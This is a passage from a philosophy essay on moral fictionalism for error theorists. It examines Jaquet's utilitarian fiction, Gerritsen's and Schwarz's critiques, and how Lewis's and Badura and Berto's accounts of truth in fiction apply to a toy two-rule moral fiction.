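Utilitarianism is the theory that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much well-being, counting everyone, as any alternative. Jaquet, in *Utilitarianism for the Error Theorist*, argues that error theorists should adopt a utilitarian fiction, but the fiction he proposes does not consist of this principle. The principle is a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an action right. People who tried to apply it to every decision would do badly, because they would often lack time to work out the consequences and would tend to cheat in their own favour. Jaquet cites the philosopher Krister Bykvist's example of American commanders in Vietnam who described their planning as utilitarian calculation. Bykvist suspects they often gave extra weight to American lives.

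For this reason, utilitarians such as R. M. Hare have advised people to live by simple rules and apply the criterion only in calmer moments. Jaquet's fiction is the set of rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally accepted it. In his example, the three rules forbid all torture, all lying and all killing.

Well-being determines which rules go into the fiction, and those rules determine what is right according to it. If the best set of rules includes "lying is always wrong", then according to the fiction it is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door, even if the lie would save his victim. A judge who concluded that lying was right because it would do more good in this case would have misread the fiction.

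A list of strict prohibitions looks more like the work of a deontologist, someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Jaquet replies that his fiction would probably also contain rules that few deontologists defend. He mentions Peter Singer's views that we should give a tenth of our income to charity and that killing an infant is no worse than an early abortion. But it is far from obvious that people would be better off if everyone accepted the second view, and Jaquet has no evidence that they would.

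His argument for the fiction uses an imaginary group of choosers who must pick a moral fiction for the real world. They are perfectly rational and know everything about the people in that world, including their health, wealth, desires and relationships. The only thing they don't know is which of these people they will turn out to be. The argument has three premises.

1. We should adopt the fiction that the choosers would choose.
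2. Each chooser would choose the fiction that gives her the highest expected well-being.
3. The fiction that does this is also the one that produces the most well-being overall.

If all three are true, we should adopt the fiction that produces the most well-being overall.

Jaquet defends the first premise in three steps: we should all adopt the same fiction, we will do so only if it offers everyone something, and only the choosers' fiction does that. To support the first step, he imagines Jim, whose fiction forbids all torture, and Pam, whose fiction allows torture that saves lives. When they catch a terrorist who has planted a bomb, their moral views make it harder to agree on what to do. Jaquet also worries that people who often disagreed would stop pretending. He has noticed that people losing an argument with a vegan often say that morality is subjective, and error theorists would find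 it even easier to avoid the argument this way.

The third step is much weaker. Jaquet asks us to imagine each person instead choosing a fiction purely in their own interest. He would choose one in which an act is right if it is good for Jaquet, and almost nobody else would accept it. This shows that a shared fiction can't be tailored to one person. But there are many fictions between that one and the choosers' fiction, and ordinary morality already offers most people something, since it protects nearly everyone from theft and assault. Jaquet needs a reason to prefer the choosers' fiction to all of these, and it is not enough that everyone could accept it.

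Don Loeb, another philosopher, doubts that error theorists would choose a moral fiction by its usefulness at all. Someone who cares about equality would want a fiction in which equality matters, whether or not it was the most advantageous. Jaquet answers that if people care about equality, then equality is one of their ends, so a calculation of their well-being already includes it. He adds that everyone's concerns should count equally, because if error theory is true, nobody's concerns are closer to the moral facts than anyone else's. This is consistent, but it has the ugly consequence that if most people in a society despised a minority and wanted to keep it down, that desire would count towards the total too.

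The second and third premises are easier to assess because they involve some simple arithmetic. Suppose there are *n* positions in the real world, P₁ to Pₙ, and let W(F, P₁) be the well-being of the person in the first position if people adopt fiction F. A chooser has an equal chance of ending up in each position, so her expected well-being under F is

(1/n) × [W(F, P₁) + W(F, P₂) + … + W(F, Pₙ)].

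The sum in the brackets is the overall well-being under F. Overall well-being is therefore *n* times a chooser's expected well-being, so the same fiction comes first on both measures.

This works only if the number of people is the same under every fiction, and moral rules about contraception and family size could easily change that number. Suppose one fiction would lead to ten people with 10 units of well-being each, and another to twenty people with 6 each. The second produces more total well-being (120 units against 100), but a chooser who was certain to exist either way would prefer the first. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, though Jaquet could repair it by aiming for the highest average well-being.

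He spends more time on an objection from John Rawls, who used a similar group of choosers in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose there are two positions and two institutions. The first institution gives 100 units of well-being to the person in one position and 20 to the person in the other. The second gives them 40 and 60. A chooser with an equal chance of ending up in either position expects 60 from the first institution and 50 from the second, so she picks the first. Rawls thought that choosers should not know their chances, and that they would then prepare for the worst and pick the second, where the worse-off person gets 40 instead of 20.

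As Jaquet reads him, Rawls did not tell his choosers the chances because choosers who knew them would accept even slavery if it produced the most well-being, which conflicts with our moral intuitions. Jaquet replies that an error theorist has no reason to trust moral intuitions. This is a good reply, but a chooser might also have entirely selfish reasons to dislike the risk of ending up with 20 units. The second premise rules this out by counting her as irrational. And having set moral intuitions aside, Jaquet can't use them to check his results. If someone calculated that the best fiction permitted slavery, the fact that slavery seems monstrous would not show that the calculation was wrong.

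The choosers can do the calculation because they know everything else about the world, but nobody in the real world does. Suppose a moral fiction had to settle only thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether lying is always wrong. There would be more than a billion possible fictions, and for each one we would need to know how well every person on earth would fare if people generally accepted it. That depends on things like how well parents could teach the rules and how often people would break them. Social scientists can sometimes estimate the effects of a single rule, but nobody is close to being able to compare whole moralities this way.

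So Jaquet's fiction may have definite content, although hardly any of it is known. Similarly, the description "the longest novel published in 1866" may pick out exactly one book, but someone who has only the description cannot tell you how the book ends. An AI system that predicted social consequences far better than people do could help identify the fiction, whether or not we should call that *moral* skill.

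### Gerritsen's second revolution

Jaquet's choosers have to care about everyone because they don't know who they will turn out to be. Real people do know who they are, and Gerritsen argues that the fiction most useful to them would leave out many duties that most people now recognise. If so, Joyce's fictionalists would have to radically change both their attitude to morality and its content.

The argument relies on a comparison with David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show that moral restraint is rational for people who care only about satisfying their own preferences. Gauthier and Joyce both justify morality without assuming any moral claims, and both appeal to the benefits of cooperation, though Gauthier was not an error theorist. Gauthier argued that each of us does better if other people restrain themselves, and they will do so only if we restrain ourselves in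 return. Since people can often tell when someone is only pretending to, we do better by becoming people who actually keep the rules.

On this view, we benefit from restraining ourselves only towards people who can do something for us in return. Gauthier accepted that his theory therefore implies no duties to animals or to distant societies with which we don't cooperate. It also implies no duties to people who will live after we are dead, even if we leave them a world they can't live in, and it doesn't protect people whose disabilities prevent them from cooperating on equal terms. Gerritsen concludes that Joyce's fictionalists would drop the same duties.

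These results are evidence against Gauthier's theory but not against a moral fiction, because nobody claims that the fiction is true. But Joyce wants to reassure people that life could go on much as before if everyone accepted error theory, and Gerritsen thinks he can't offer that reassurance if the fiction leaves out so much.

One objection to Gerritsen is that people could not change their moral thinking so much, or that the effort would not be worth it. Gerritsen answers that they would only have to stop thinking in moral terms about certain people, just as hardly anyone thinks in moral terms about whether to go for a run. They would have no new duties to learn. They would also have a motive, since many would be glad to stop feeling obliged to give to overseas disaster relief. And they would have plenty of time, and could bring up their children with the new fiction from the start.

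This reply affects what is true in the fiction. Gerritsen's fictionalists would have no moral view about ruining the lives of future people, rather than pretending that it is *permissible*, so the fiction would not settle whether it is. A judge would therefore misread the fiction by reporting that it permits us to poison the oceans, or by reporting that it forbids this.

A second objection is that people care about others, and Joyce, unlike Gauthier, can count their unselfish preferences. Gerritsen replies that these preferences extend to too few people. Psychologists have found that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them, are close to them, or are suffering in front of them. A photograph of one drowned refugee can move people who feel nothing when they read the number of the dead. Disabled people might do better than strangers, because most people know someone who is disabled,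 but their protection would depend on how many others happened to care.

The evidence on empathy shows that people care less about strangers and animals, not that they don't care at all. That may be enough to remove demanding duties, such as giving away a large part of one's income, but it is a less convincing reason to remove easy ones. Most people give up nothing by following a rule against torturing cats, and cruelty to cats upsets a lot of people, so a fiction that served their preferences could easily keep the rule. Gerritsen's list of missing duties is probably too long, but the general point still holds, since even the rule about cats would be there for the sake of the people whom cruelty upsets.

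Jaquet partly agrees. His choosers might turn out to be foreigners, so his fiction would protect foreigners. But he assumes the choosers know they will be moral agents, so they can't turn out to be cats or newborn babies. He accepts the consequence that the fiction would include duties to animals and babies only because moral agents care about them.

Gerritsen's fiction is somewhat easier to find than Jaquet's, because we could start with existing morality and remove the duties that don't benefit us. But people would disagree about which duties to remove, since the same rule benefits some and burdens others. A landowner gains more from strict property rules than a tenant does. If no single fiction is best for every member of the group, as may be the case, the fiction's content would depend on what they could bargain for, and we would have to know how the bargaining went to learn what it contained.

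### A fiction for one person

Schwarz, in *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, thinks that Gerritsen has not gone far enough. Gerritsen and Joyce both ask which fiction a group should adopt, but no individual can make that choice. A person can decide only which fiction to accept and perhaps which one to recommend.

Schwarz compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both betray, but each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If they are selfish and will never meet again, the fact that silence is best for the pair gives neither a reason to stay silent. Similarly, a moral fiction might be the best one for everyone to share without being the best one for any particular person to accept.

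Schwarz argues that the best fiction for a selfish person would be one in which a thing is good if and only if it serves that person. Such a fiction would leave out the interests of other people in the community, along with those of animals and future generations. If everyone adopted a fiction like this, they would all be worse off, because everyone benefits from rules against cheating and breaking promises, even though each person would do better still by being the only one to break them.

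The selfish fiction has only one principle, and a person can apply hers about as well as she understands her own interests. It could help with self-control, since "you must not have another drink" might be one of its rules. But each person would have a different selfish fiction, so a judge who had mastered one would know nothing about what was right according to another person's.

Schwarz mentions two ways to resist this conclusion and says he believes neither. The first is that cooperation is in our interest anyway, because other people notice and remember cheats. The second is that it would be hard to live by a selfish fiction while recommending an unselfish one to everyone else. He dismisses the second too quickly. Joyce's fictionalist is supposed to be so absorbed in the fiction that she hardly notices she is pretending, and she would find it hard to be absorbed in one set of rules while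 constantly talking as if she accepted another.

Dockstader (2019) explains in *Reactionary moral fictionalism* that Joyce also denies that there can be a lone fictionalist. A speaker can't turn her assertions into pretence just by deciding to, because listeners who don't know about the pretence will take her to be sincere. Joyce therefore wants a group of error theorists to pretend together. Pretending together might force the members to share a way of talking, but it doesn't stop any of them from accepting a different fiction in private, so it doesn't answer Schwarz.

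Dockstader also starts from the individual, but he recommends that certain error theorists quietly drop morality wherever they can, and use it as a fiction only when it would harm them not to. That fiction would presumably be whatever morality the people around them believed, since they would be using it to get by in conversation with those people. If he is right, a person who looks after her own interests may not need a private fiction, selfish or otherwise.

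Schwarz prefers another answer. Fictionalists tell us to adopt the fiction that best serves our desires, but they don't tell us what to desire, and most of us are not entirely selfish. Schwarz wants other people, animals and future generations to do well. A fiction that served these desires might well give moral value to the well-being of others. This would also help with Gerritsen's objection.

But he finds a problem with this answer. Perhaps he wants animals to do well partly because he believes their suffering matters morally. A fictionalist wants him to give up that belief. If his desire depends on the belief, it rests on a mistake, so he can't use it to choose a fiction. To know which fiction serves us best, we would first have to separate the desires that depend on our moral beliefs from those that don't.

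This would be easy if moral beliefs motivated us in a simple way. Schwarz imagines people whose deepest desire is to obey God. They would fast on Fridays or eat pretzels, depending on which they believed God wanted. We could tell exactly which of their desires would disappear if they stopped believing in God. Most people's moral desires don't work like this. When Schwarz watches a film about factory farming, he wants the farming to stop, but not because he has noticed that it lacks a special property of goodness. He sees no way to tell how much of that desire would remain without his moral beliefs.

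Schwarz presents this as a problem for fictionalists, but it is equally a problem for Gerritsen, who also counts only preferences that come from empathy and not those that come from moral belief. If we can't separate the two kinds of preference, we can't tell how many duties the most useful fiction would lose. We could perhaps wait and see which desires people kept after they became error theorists, but some of those desires might be left over from their old beliefs and fade within a generation.

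### When two people accept different fictions

Jaquet's third reason for wanting everyone to adopt the same fiction is that people with different fictions would talk past each other. He imagines a brother and sister playing separate games. The boy pretends that their father is a king, and the girl pretends that he is an ogre. The boy says that Dad wears a crown and never eats children, and the girl says that Dad eats children and never wears a crown. They seem to contradict each other, but each is right about their own game.

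Jim and Pam would be in the same position if Jim announced that they must not torture the terrorist and Pam announced that they must. Both could accept that torturing him is wrong according to Jim's fiction and right according to Pam's. Jaquet thinks they would be aware that they were talking past each other, but he also says that each would think the other morally corrupt. These claims seem hard to reconcile. Perhaps Jim and Pam would condemn each other while absorbed in their fictions and see the misunderstanding only when they stepped back.

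The objection that fictionalists would talk past each other comes from Toby Svoboda, who argues in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* that error theorists should replace moral beliefs with attitudes that are neither true nor false, and that they could still disagree morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes one way this could work. If moral convictions are desires, two people disagree when their desires can't both be satisfied. A fictionalist can give the same account of Jim and Pam. Jim's fiction moves him to protect the terrorist and Pam's moves her to torture the terrorist, and they can't both get what they want.

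That makes the conflict real, but a better reader of moral fictions could not resolve it. Such a reader could tell Jim that his fiction forbids torture and Pam that hers allows it, but they both know this already. They can still argue about which fiction to share. If they both want as few people as possible to die, they can look for evidence on whether a society that allows torture in emergencies saves more lives. If they want different things, each may already have the fiction that is more useful to them, and by the standard of usefulness neither has chosen the wrong one.

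## What Lewis's analyses say about a moral fiction

Suppose a group has agreed on a moral fiction and written down its explicit truths. The members still need a rule of generation to work out what else is true in it, and Lewis's analyses are the obvious ones to try. Lewis discussed moral fictionalism in "Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism", in Kalderon's edited collection *Fictionalism in Metaphysics* (2005). He described it as making believe that morality is true, "errors and all", but he did not apply his analyses to it there. We can see what happens when we apply the analyses by using a made-up fiction with only two rules.

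### A fiction with two rules

1. Seriously injuring someone who has not consented is wrong.
2. Keeping a promise is never wrong.

Nobody would want to live by these rules, but they are simple enough that we can check every step. To get a verdict on an act, we add a description of the act to the two rules and ask what is true in the resulting story, as in the four cases below.

- *The spiteful attack.* Ben breaks Carl's arm out of spite. Carl has not consented and Ben has made no promises, so rule 1 settles that the attack is wrong.
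- *The promised attack.* Ben promises his brother that he will break Carl's arm, and he keeps the promise. The attack is wrong by rule 1 and not wrong by rule 2.
- *The settlers.* A couple on a barren island have children, knowing that the children will have hard lives. They injure nobody who already exists and they keep no promise, so neither rule covers what they do.
- *The neighbour.* Ann is hiding from a man who wants to attack her. Her neighbour tells him where she is, and he injures her badly. It is unclear whether the neighbour has injured Ann too, so it is unclear whether rule 1 applies to him.

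The two rules do not contradict each other on their own, because both could be true in a world where nobody ever keeps a promise by injuring someone. If we applied Lewis's analyses to the rules alone, it would be true in the fiction that nobody ever does this. That would be a silly way to remove the conflict, so the story has to include the description of the act.

### If moral facts are impossible

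Lewis's analyses use possible worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. Nobody can know something false, so both rules must be true at those worlds. Whether there are any such worlds depends on why there are no moral facts.

Some arguments for error theory don't rule out possible worlds with moral facts. Perl (2022), in *Formulating moral error theory*, describes an error theorist who argues, as Mackie did, that if there were an objective moral standard, people would tend to agree about what it demands, and that they don't. There are possible worlds where people do agree, so this argument does not show that moral facts are impossible. Joyce's argument is harder to reconcile with such worlds, because if reasons by their nature depend on what people want, there are no categorical reasons in any possible world, and nothing could be wrong in Joyce's sense.

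On Joyce's view, then, no possible world contains someone who tells the two-rule story as known fact. Badura (2016), in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision*, explains that Lewis's analyses make every claim vacuously true in such a story. It is true in the fiction that the spiteful attack is wrong, but also that it is not wrong and that Carl is made of glass. Badura also points out that any two impossible stories would have the same content, so Jaquet's utilitarian fiction would be the same as Schwarz's selfish one. No judge could get a verdict wrong, so none could be better than another.

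Lewis might not have worried about this, because he thought we could correct morality's errors and still have morality. In his chapter in Kalderon's collection, he compares it to an ancient theory of sunrise. The ancients believed in an absolute vertical, a direction that is the same everywhere on earth, and they thought the rising sun moved along it. They were mistaken, but their theory also described how high the sun stands above the horizon, and that useful part doesn't depend on the mistake. If the errors in morality are like this, we could remove the impossible part of the fiction and keep the rest. But then we would hardly need a fiction, since we could believe the corrected morality. Joyce also can't accept this solution, because he thinks morality without categorical reasons would no longer be morality.

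### Adding impossible worlds

Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, keep the main idea of Analysis 2 but add *impossible* worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Unlike a possible world, an impossible world doesn't have to obey the laws of logic. It is more like a list of sentences, which can include a contradiction without including every other sentence. They assume that for any two sentences there is a world where one is true and the other is not. So there are worlds where the spiteful attack is wrong but Carl is not made of glass.

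Their main example is *Sylvan's Box*, a story by the logician Graham Priest about a man who opens a box and finds that it is empty and also contains a figurine. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but readers don't conclude that everything is true in the story.

To choose among these worlds, Badura and Berto borrow from the theory of belief revision, which studies how people should change their minds when they learn something new. A reader starts with a ranking of worlds from most to least plausible. Whenever she reads a sentence, she moves all the worlds where it is true above all the worlds where it is not, and otherwise leaves the ranking alone. Roughly, a claim is true in the story if it holds at all the most plausible worlds that fit the story. The reader need not believe the story, because she can return to her old ranking when she closes the book. This fits fictionalism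 well, since Joyce's fictionalists also go along with claims they would deny if asked in earnest.

This saves the two-rule fiction from vacuous truth. Someone who reads the rules moves the worlds where they are true up her plausibility ranking, and the most plausible of these are otherwise much like the world she thinks she lives in. But impossible worlds need not obey any logic, so at some of them rule 1 is true, Ben injures Carl without his consent, and the attack is not wrong. If readers don't rank those worlds low, there is no verdict even on the spiteful attack. Badura and Berto admit that the logic of their story operator is very weak, and they allow extra conditions on the ranking to strengthen it. Sensible readers would surely rank a world higher if the rules there apply to the cases they describe, but Badura and Berto have to rely on the reader's sense of what is plausible where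 Lewis could rely on logic.

A shared fiction also needs a shared ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Badura and Berto give up the condition that no single person's ranking always prevails. They order the members of the community by authority, so that the top member's ranking decides and the others only break ties. For a novel, they suggest putting the author at the top. But a moral fiction has no author, and whoever took the top place could decide almost alone what was wrong according to the fiction.

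Their definition also causes trouble when the community's beliefs conflict with the story. As stated, it keeps everything the community commonly believes true at the worlds that count. This is harmless when people read about Holmes, but a community of error theorists commonly believes that nothing is wrong. It would then be true in their moral fiction both that nothing is wrong and that the spiteful attack is wrong. Badura and Berto probably don't intend this, since they say that readers adjust their beliefs to make room for the story. To allow for that, the definition would have to let readers set aside any beliefs the story contradicts.

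### Cutting the promised attack into consistent parts

The promised attack would be contradictory even if moral facts were possible, so let us suppose for now that they are. When a story contradicts itself by accident, Lewis deletes just enough of it to make it consistent. For example, Watson has only one war wound, but Doyle puts it in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. There are usually several ways to make the deletion, each leaving a different consistent fragment. We work out what is true in each fragment and then combine the results. A claim is true in the original story by the method of *intersection* if it is true in every fragment, and by the method of *union* if it is true in at least one.

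The simplest way to make the promised attack consistent is to delete one of the rules. Suppose Ben carries out both attacks in the same story, one out of spite and one to keep a promise.

| Claim | Fragment with rule 1 only | Fragment with rule 2 only | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promised attack is wrong | True | Not true | Not true | True |
| The promised attack is not wrong | Not true | True | Not true | True |
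| The promised attack is both wrong and not wrong | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true |
| The spiteful attack is wrong | True | Not true | Not true | True |

Intersection leaves open whether the promised attack is wrong, which seems reasonable when the rules conflict. But it also leaves open whether the spiteful attack is wrong. Neither rule is in both fragments, so neither is true in the fiction, and a single promise to hurt someone removes the fiction's ban on injuring people. Lewis first proposed intersection, but by 1983 he thought it lost too much of what a story explicitly says.

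We could strike out only a rule's verdict on attacks that keep a promise, rather than the whole rule. The spiteful attack would then be wrong in both fragments and so, by intersection, wrong in the fiction. Lewis left some room for choices like this, since he thought that fragments might follow a story's natural divisions. He believed that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through, and he suggested that the book without its final chapters might be one consistent fragment. But a moral rule isn't divided into chapters, so somebody has to decide how much of it to cut, and the verdicts depend on that decision.

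Union, which Lewis came to prefer, keeps both rules in full. It is true in the fiction that the promised attack is wrong, and true that it is not wrong, but not true that it is both. This works well for Watson. It is true that he was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places, because he has only one wound. But a moral fiction is supposed to guide people, and Ben can't use this one to decide whether to break Carl's arm, because he can appeal to rule 2 if he wants to do it.

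Higginbotham (2021), in *Truth in (Impossible) Fictions*, thinks Lewis's approach works for accidental contradictions, such as Watson's wound, but fails for *Sylvan's Box*, where the contradiction is the point of the story. No consistent fragment of that story contains a box that is both empty and full. Conflicts between moral rules are usually accidental, so Lewis's method suits them better than Badura and Berto's, which can make it true that the promised attack is both wrong and not wrong.

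Badura and Berto's ranking could also settle the conflict. If everyone in the community thinks that a promise can't excuse an injury, they may find it most plausible that rule 2 somehow fails to cover this attack. But they would then have decided the case by their own moral opinions rather than by the rules.

Lewis's fragments don't solve the problem of vacuous truth. If no moral claim could be true, a fragment that contains even one moral rule is still impossible, and everything is vacuously true in it. We would have to delete both rules to get a possible story. A fictionalist who accepts Joyce's argument therefore needs something like impossible worlds before it makes sense to talk about union or intersection.

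### What the actual world can add

Suppose one of these repairs works, so that there are worlds where the rules are true. Under Analysis 1, we then fill in the rest of the story from the actual world, which works well for non-moral facts. Imagine a community adopted the two rules before anyone knew that lead damages children's brains. Lead paint in a nursery could still seriously injure a child in the fiction, just as a bacterium makes Katerina Ivanovna ill in Dostoevsky's novel. Using the paint there would then be wrong according to the fiction, although nobody in the community knew it, and a judge who knew more about poisons could correct them.

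The settlers' case is harder. Facts about the actual world can determine how hungry their children will be, but if error theory is true, the actual world contains no moral facts to determine whether having the children is wrong. If both rules are true in two worlds that differ only in whether the settlers act wrongly, we have to know which of the two is closer to the actual world to apply Analysis 1.

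Perhaps they are equally close, like worlds that differ only in Holmes's blood type. On this *silent* reading of Analysis 1, the fiction leaves open whether the settlers act wrongly.

Alternatively, the world where the settlers act wrongly may be further from the actual world, because it contains an extra wrong and the actual world contains none. Similarly, a story about one ghost in London doesn't imply that the rest of the city is full of ghosts. On this *permissive* reading, the closest worlds add as few wrongs as the rules allow, so anything the rules don't cover isn't wrong.

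A good argument supports the permissive reading. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, compare moral claims with the claim that Barack Obama has supernatural powers. Since there are no such powers, it is false that he has them and true that he does not. They say that an error theorist should likewise accept that lying is *not* impermissible. By the same reasoning, it is actually true that the settlers do not act wrongly. Under Analysis 1, actual truths are also true in a story when nothing in the story conflicts with them, so this one should be too.

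Perl gives a reason to doubt this. He is replying to Christine Tiefensee, who argues that error theory does not fit the usual account of words like "must" and "may". On that account, a moral claim relies on a standard that ranks worlds from better to worse. If the standard ranks all worlds equally, everything is permissible, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. Error theorists want neither result. Perl says they don't need a standard of their own. They can agree that there are many ways of ranking worlds and deny that any of them is *the* objective moral standard.

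He compares this with tax law. Someone discussing Australian law who says that you may not deduct your mortgage interest takes it for granted that Australia has laws. Similarly, someone who says that killing isn't wrong normally takes it for granted that there is a moral standard, and adds that killing doesn't violate it. Error theorists can reject that claim as firmly as they reject the claim that killing is wrong. If Perl is right, "the settlers do not act wrongly", in its ordinary sense, is not an actual truth that we could bring into the fiction. The fiction does have a moral standard, which the settlers violate at one of the two worlds but not at the other. The actual world has no moral standard for either world's to resemble, so neither world seems closer to it.

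Counting wrongs is also a problem. One world might have a single principle against injuring people, and another a single principle against making people suffer. They have the same number of principles, but the second world probably contains more wrong acts, including what the settlers do. Badura quotes Lewis's list for comparing worlds, which puts avoiding large violations of the laws of nature first and matching particular facts over as large a region as possible second. Lewis drew up this list with physical events in mind, and it doesn't settle whether we should count moral principles, wrong acts, or neither.

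The neighbour's case is difficult for a different reason. We can take everything that happened to Ann from the actual world, including what the neighbour said and what her attacker did next. But if two worlds match in all of this, the neighbour injured her in both or in neither, unless people mean different things by "injured". The permissive reading doesn't help either, because it clears people whose acts the rules don't cover, and it is unclear whether rule 1 covers the neighbour's act.

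### Whether permission is a moral status

If the permissive reading is right, the settlers do not act wrongly in the fiction, but this does not immediately imply that they are *permitted* to have children. Streumer and Wodak deny that an act must be permissible if it is not impermissible. They illustrate this with spiritual pollution of the kind Joyce describes. A house that is not spiritually impure is not therefore spiritually pure, because spiritual purity does not exist either. If permission is a moral status, as purity is a spiritual one, then a world where the settlers have permission contains something moral that the actual world lacks, just as a world where they act wrongly does. The closest worlds might then be ones where having the children is neither wrong nor permissible.

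Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is *weakly* permissible if nothing forbids it, as with pouring a cup of coffee. It is *strongly* permissible if something justifies it, as self-defense can justify killing. Only strong permission is a moral status. Hamer compares weak permission to the godlessness of the universe, which is the absence of a supernatural property. Lewis seems to have had weak permission in mind when he wrote, in a note to the chapter in Kalderon's collection, that permissions are "absences of obligations to refrain".

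The distinction seems right, and it means that the settlers have only weak permission on the permissive reading. This would matter if they had to injure someone to have their children. A strong permission might justify the injury, as self-defence does in ordinary morality, but a weak one could not.

Streumer and Wodak object that it is arbitrary to treat permission as the absence of prohibition, when we could equally treat prohibition as the absence of permission. Hamer offers a reason to treat everything as permitted until something forbids it. If everything is instead forbidden until something justifies it, then when nothing justifies either pouring the coffee or not pouring it, both are forbidden. With permission as the default, we are free to do either.

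We can easily end up with the wrong starting point. Badura and Berto suggest a rule to explain why readers refuse to imagine that eating babies is right. Under this rule, if something is not morally OK in the actual world, readers rank worlds where it is OK below the story's other worlds. Suppose "OK" means strong permission. An error theorist thinks nothing is OK in this sense, so the rule favours worlds where as little as possible is OK. In the two-rule fiction, neither having children nor staying childless would then be OK for the settlers.

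On the silent reading, the fiction doesn't settle whether pouring a cup of coffee is wrong, because neither of the two rules mentions coffee. That is a problem, because anyone who thought a real moral code left this open would have misunderstood the code, just as a reader who thought the number of Holmes's nostrils was an open question would have misunderstood the stories.

The permissive reading is right about coffee but badly wrong about other cases. Someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond does not injure the child, so on the permissive reading he does nothing wrong. We might accept this about a toy fiction, but Joyce's outline of morality is also very short. If it were the whole of the fiction's explicit content, most thefts and lies would not be wrong. In the fiction of Gerritsen's fictionalists, it would not be wrong to poison the oceans, although they never took a view on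 this.

Fictionalists could fix this by writing down many more rules, or by adding an explicit rule that covers everything else. According to Hamer, many legal systems allow whatever they do not prohibit. With a rule like that, pouring coffee would be permissible under an explicit rule of the fiction, and we would not need Analysis 1 to reach that conclusion.

People who share a morality know without looking anything up that pouring coffee is fine and that leaving a child to drown is not. If error theorists are right, no moral fact in the actual world distinguishes the two cases. People's beliefs about them do, and Analysis 2 takes those beliefs into account.

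### What shared beliefs can add

Under Analysis 2, we fill in the story from the beliefs openly shared in the community where it originated. If that community consists of error theorists, the only relevant belief they share is that nothing is wrong, and the problems of Analysis 1 return. A fictionalist should therefore choose as the community the moral believers from whom we inherited the fiction. They openly agree about coffee and drowning children, so both verdicts are true in the fiction. If they also openly agreed that people like the settlers act wrongly, that would be true in the fiction too.

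This would tie the fiction to the past. The background of the Holmes stories stays Victorian however much their readers change, and the background of a moral fiction would likewise remain the beliefs of the last generation to hold moral beliefs. Their great-grandchildren, who might never have held a moral belief, would have to study history to find out what was wrong according to the fiction.

Badura and Berto use the beliefs of the people who interpret the story now, which would keep the fiction up to date. But if the interpreters are error theorists, they have no moral beliefs to contribute. We could perhaps use what they accept instead. On the content version of fictionalism, and on one account that Oddie and Demetriou consider, accepting a moral claim is believing that the fiction contains it. Lying would then be wrong in the fiction because people believe that it is wrong in the fiction.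 Money does work this way, since it is worth something because people think it is. But if moral fictions did too, a judge who disagreed with everyone else about what the fiction directly contains could never be right.

Shared beliefs can also be ugly, like the racism that Analysis 2 brings into the novel about the Jewish composer. Badura and Berto can keep such beliefs out of a novel by giving its author the most authority, or by using the beliefs of later readers. A moral fiction has no author to overrule the community. If the believers openly agreed that harm to foreigners matters less, that would be true in their moral fiction. Error theorists couldn't remove this belief for being false, because they think the belief that cruelty is wrong is false too. They could argue that the fiction would be more useful without it, but that is an argument for choosing a different fiction.

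The neighbour's case is easier under Analysis 2. The neighbour acts wrongly in the fiction, whatever the word "injure" covers, as long as everyone in the community openly agrees that a person who tells an attacker where to find his victim is partly to blame for her injuries.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the believers think the settlers act wrongly and 40 per cent think they do not. Neither belief is shared, so the settlers act wrongly in some of the community's belief worlds and not in others. Neither claim is therefore true in the fiction, even though more believers hold the first.

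Badura and Berto think this is the right result for novels. They say that when critics defend rival interpretations, what is true in the story is undecided, and it would be hard to show that one side had found the real answer. The result is more worrying for moral fictions, because hard cases divide the community, so Analysis 2 seems to leave them all undecided.

But people can disagree about a question that their shared beliefs settle. Whatever follows from the shared beliefs is also true in every belief world, even if nobody has noticed. Suppose that everyone openly agrees that it is wrong to create a person whose life will contain more suffering than happiness, and that the story of the settlers says their children will have such lives. It follows that the settlers act wrongly. The 40 per cent who disagree have misunderstood their own morality, and a judge who reasons better could show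 them their mistake.

How many hard cases could be settled this way depends on which beliefs people share. Most of us hold our moral principles with exceptions we couldn't list, and much less follows from "this is usually wrong" than from "this is always wrong". Shared beliefs may also contradict each other. No possible world would then make them all true, so there would be no belief worlds. Since Analysis 2 only requires a claim to pass its test at every belief world, every claim would trivially pass.

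We could again add impossible worlds. Anyone who thinks that moral facts are impossible has to add them here too, because the believers' moral beliefs could not all be true at a possible world. But the shared beliefs can be true at an impossible world where their logical consequences are not. The unnoticed conclusion about the settlers would then belong to the fiction only if the community ranked worlds where logic holds above worlds where it doesn't.

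## Whether a storyteller can decide what is right in a story

A novelist can make it true in a novel that there are dragons just by writing that there are. If the rules of a moral fiction work the same way, whoever wrote that keeping a promise is never wrong made it true in the two-rule fiction that Ben does nothing wrong when he breaks Carl's arm to keep his word. But authors seem to have much less freedom to decide what is right in a story than to decide whether it has dragons.

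Weatherson (2004), in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, surveys cases where an author's word does not seem to be enough to make something true in a story. In his story "Death on a Freeway", Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. Craig, a driver, takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots them both. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Most readers accept the argument, the traffic and the gun, but they don't accept that Craig did the right thing, even in the story.

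### Imagining a claim and accepting it as part of the story

Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure* (Stear 2015) separates two puzzles covered by that name. The imaginative puzzle is why readers don't imagine that Craig did the right thing, and the fictionality puzzle is why that doesn't become true in the story.

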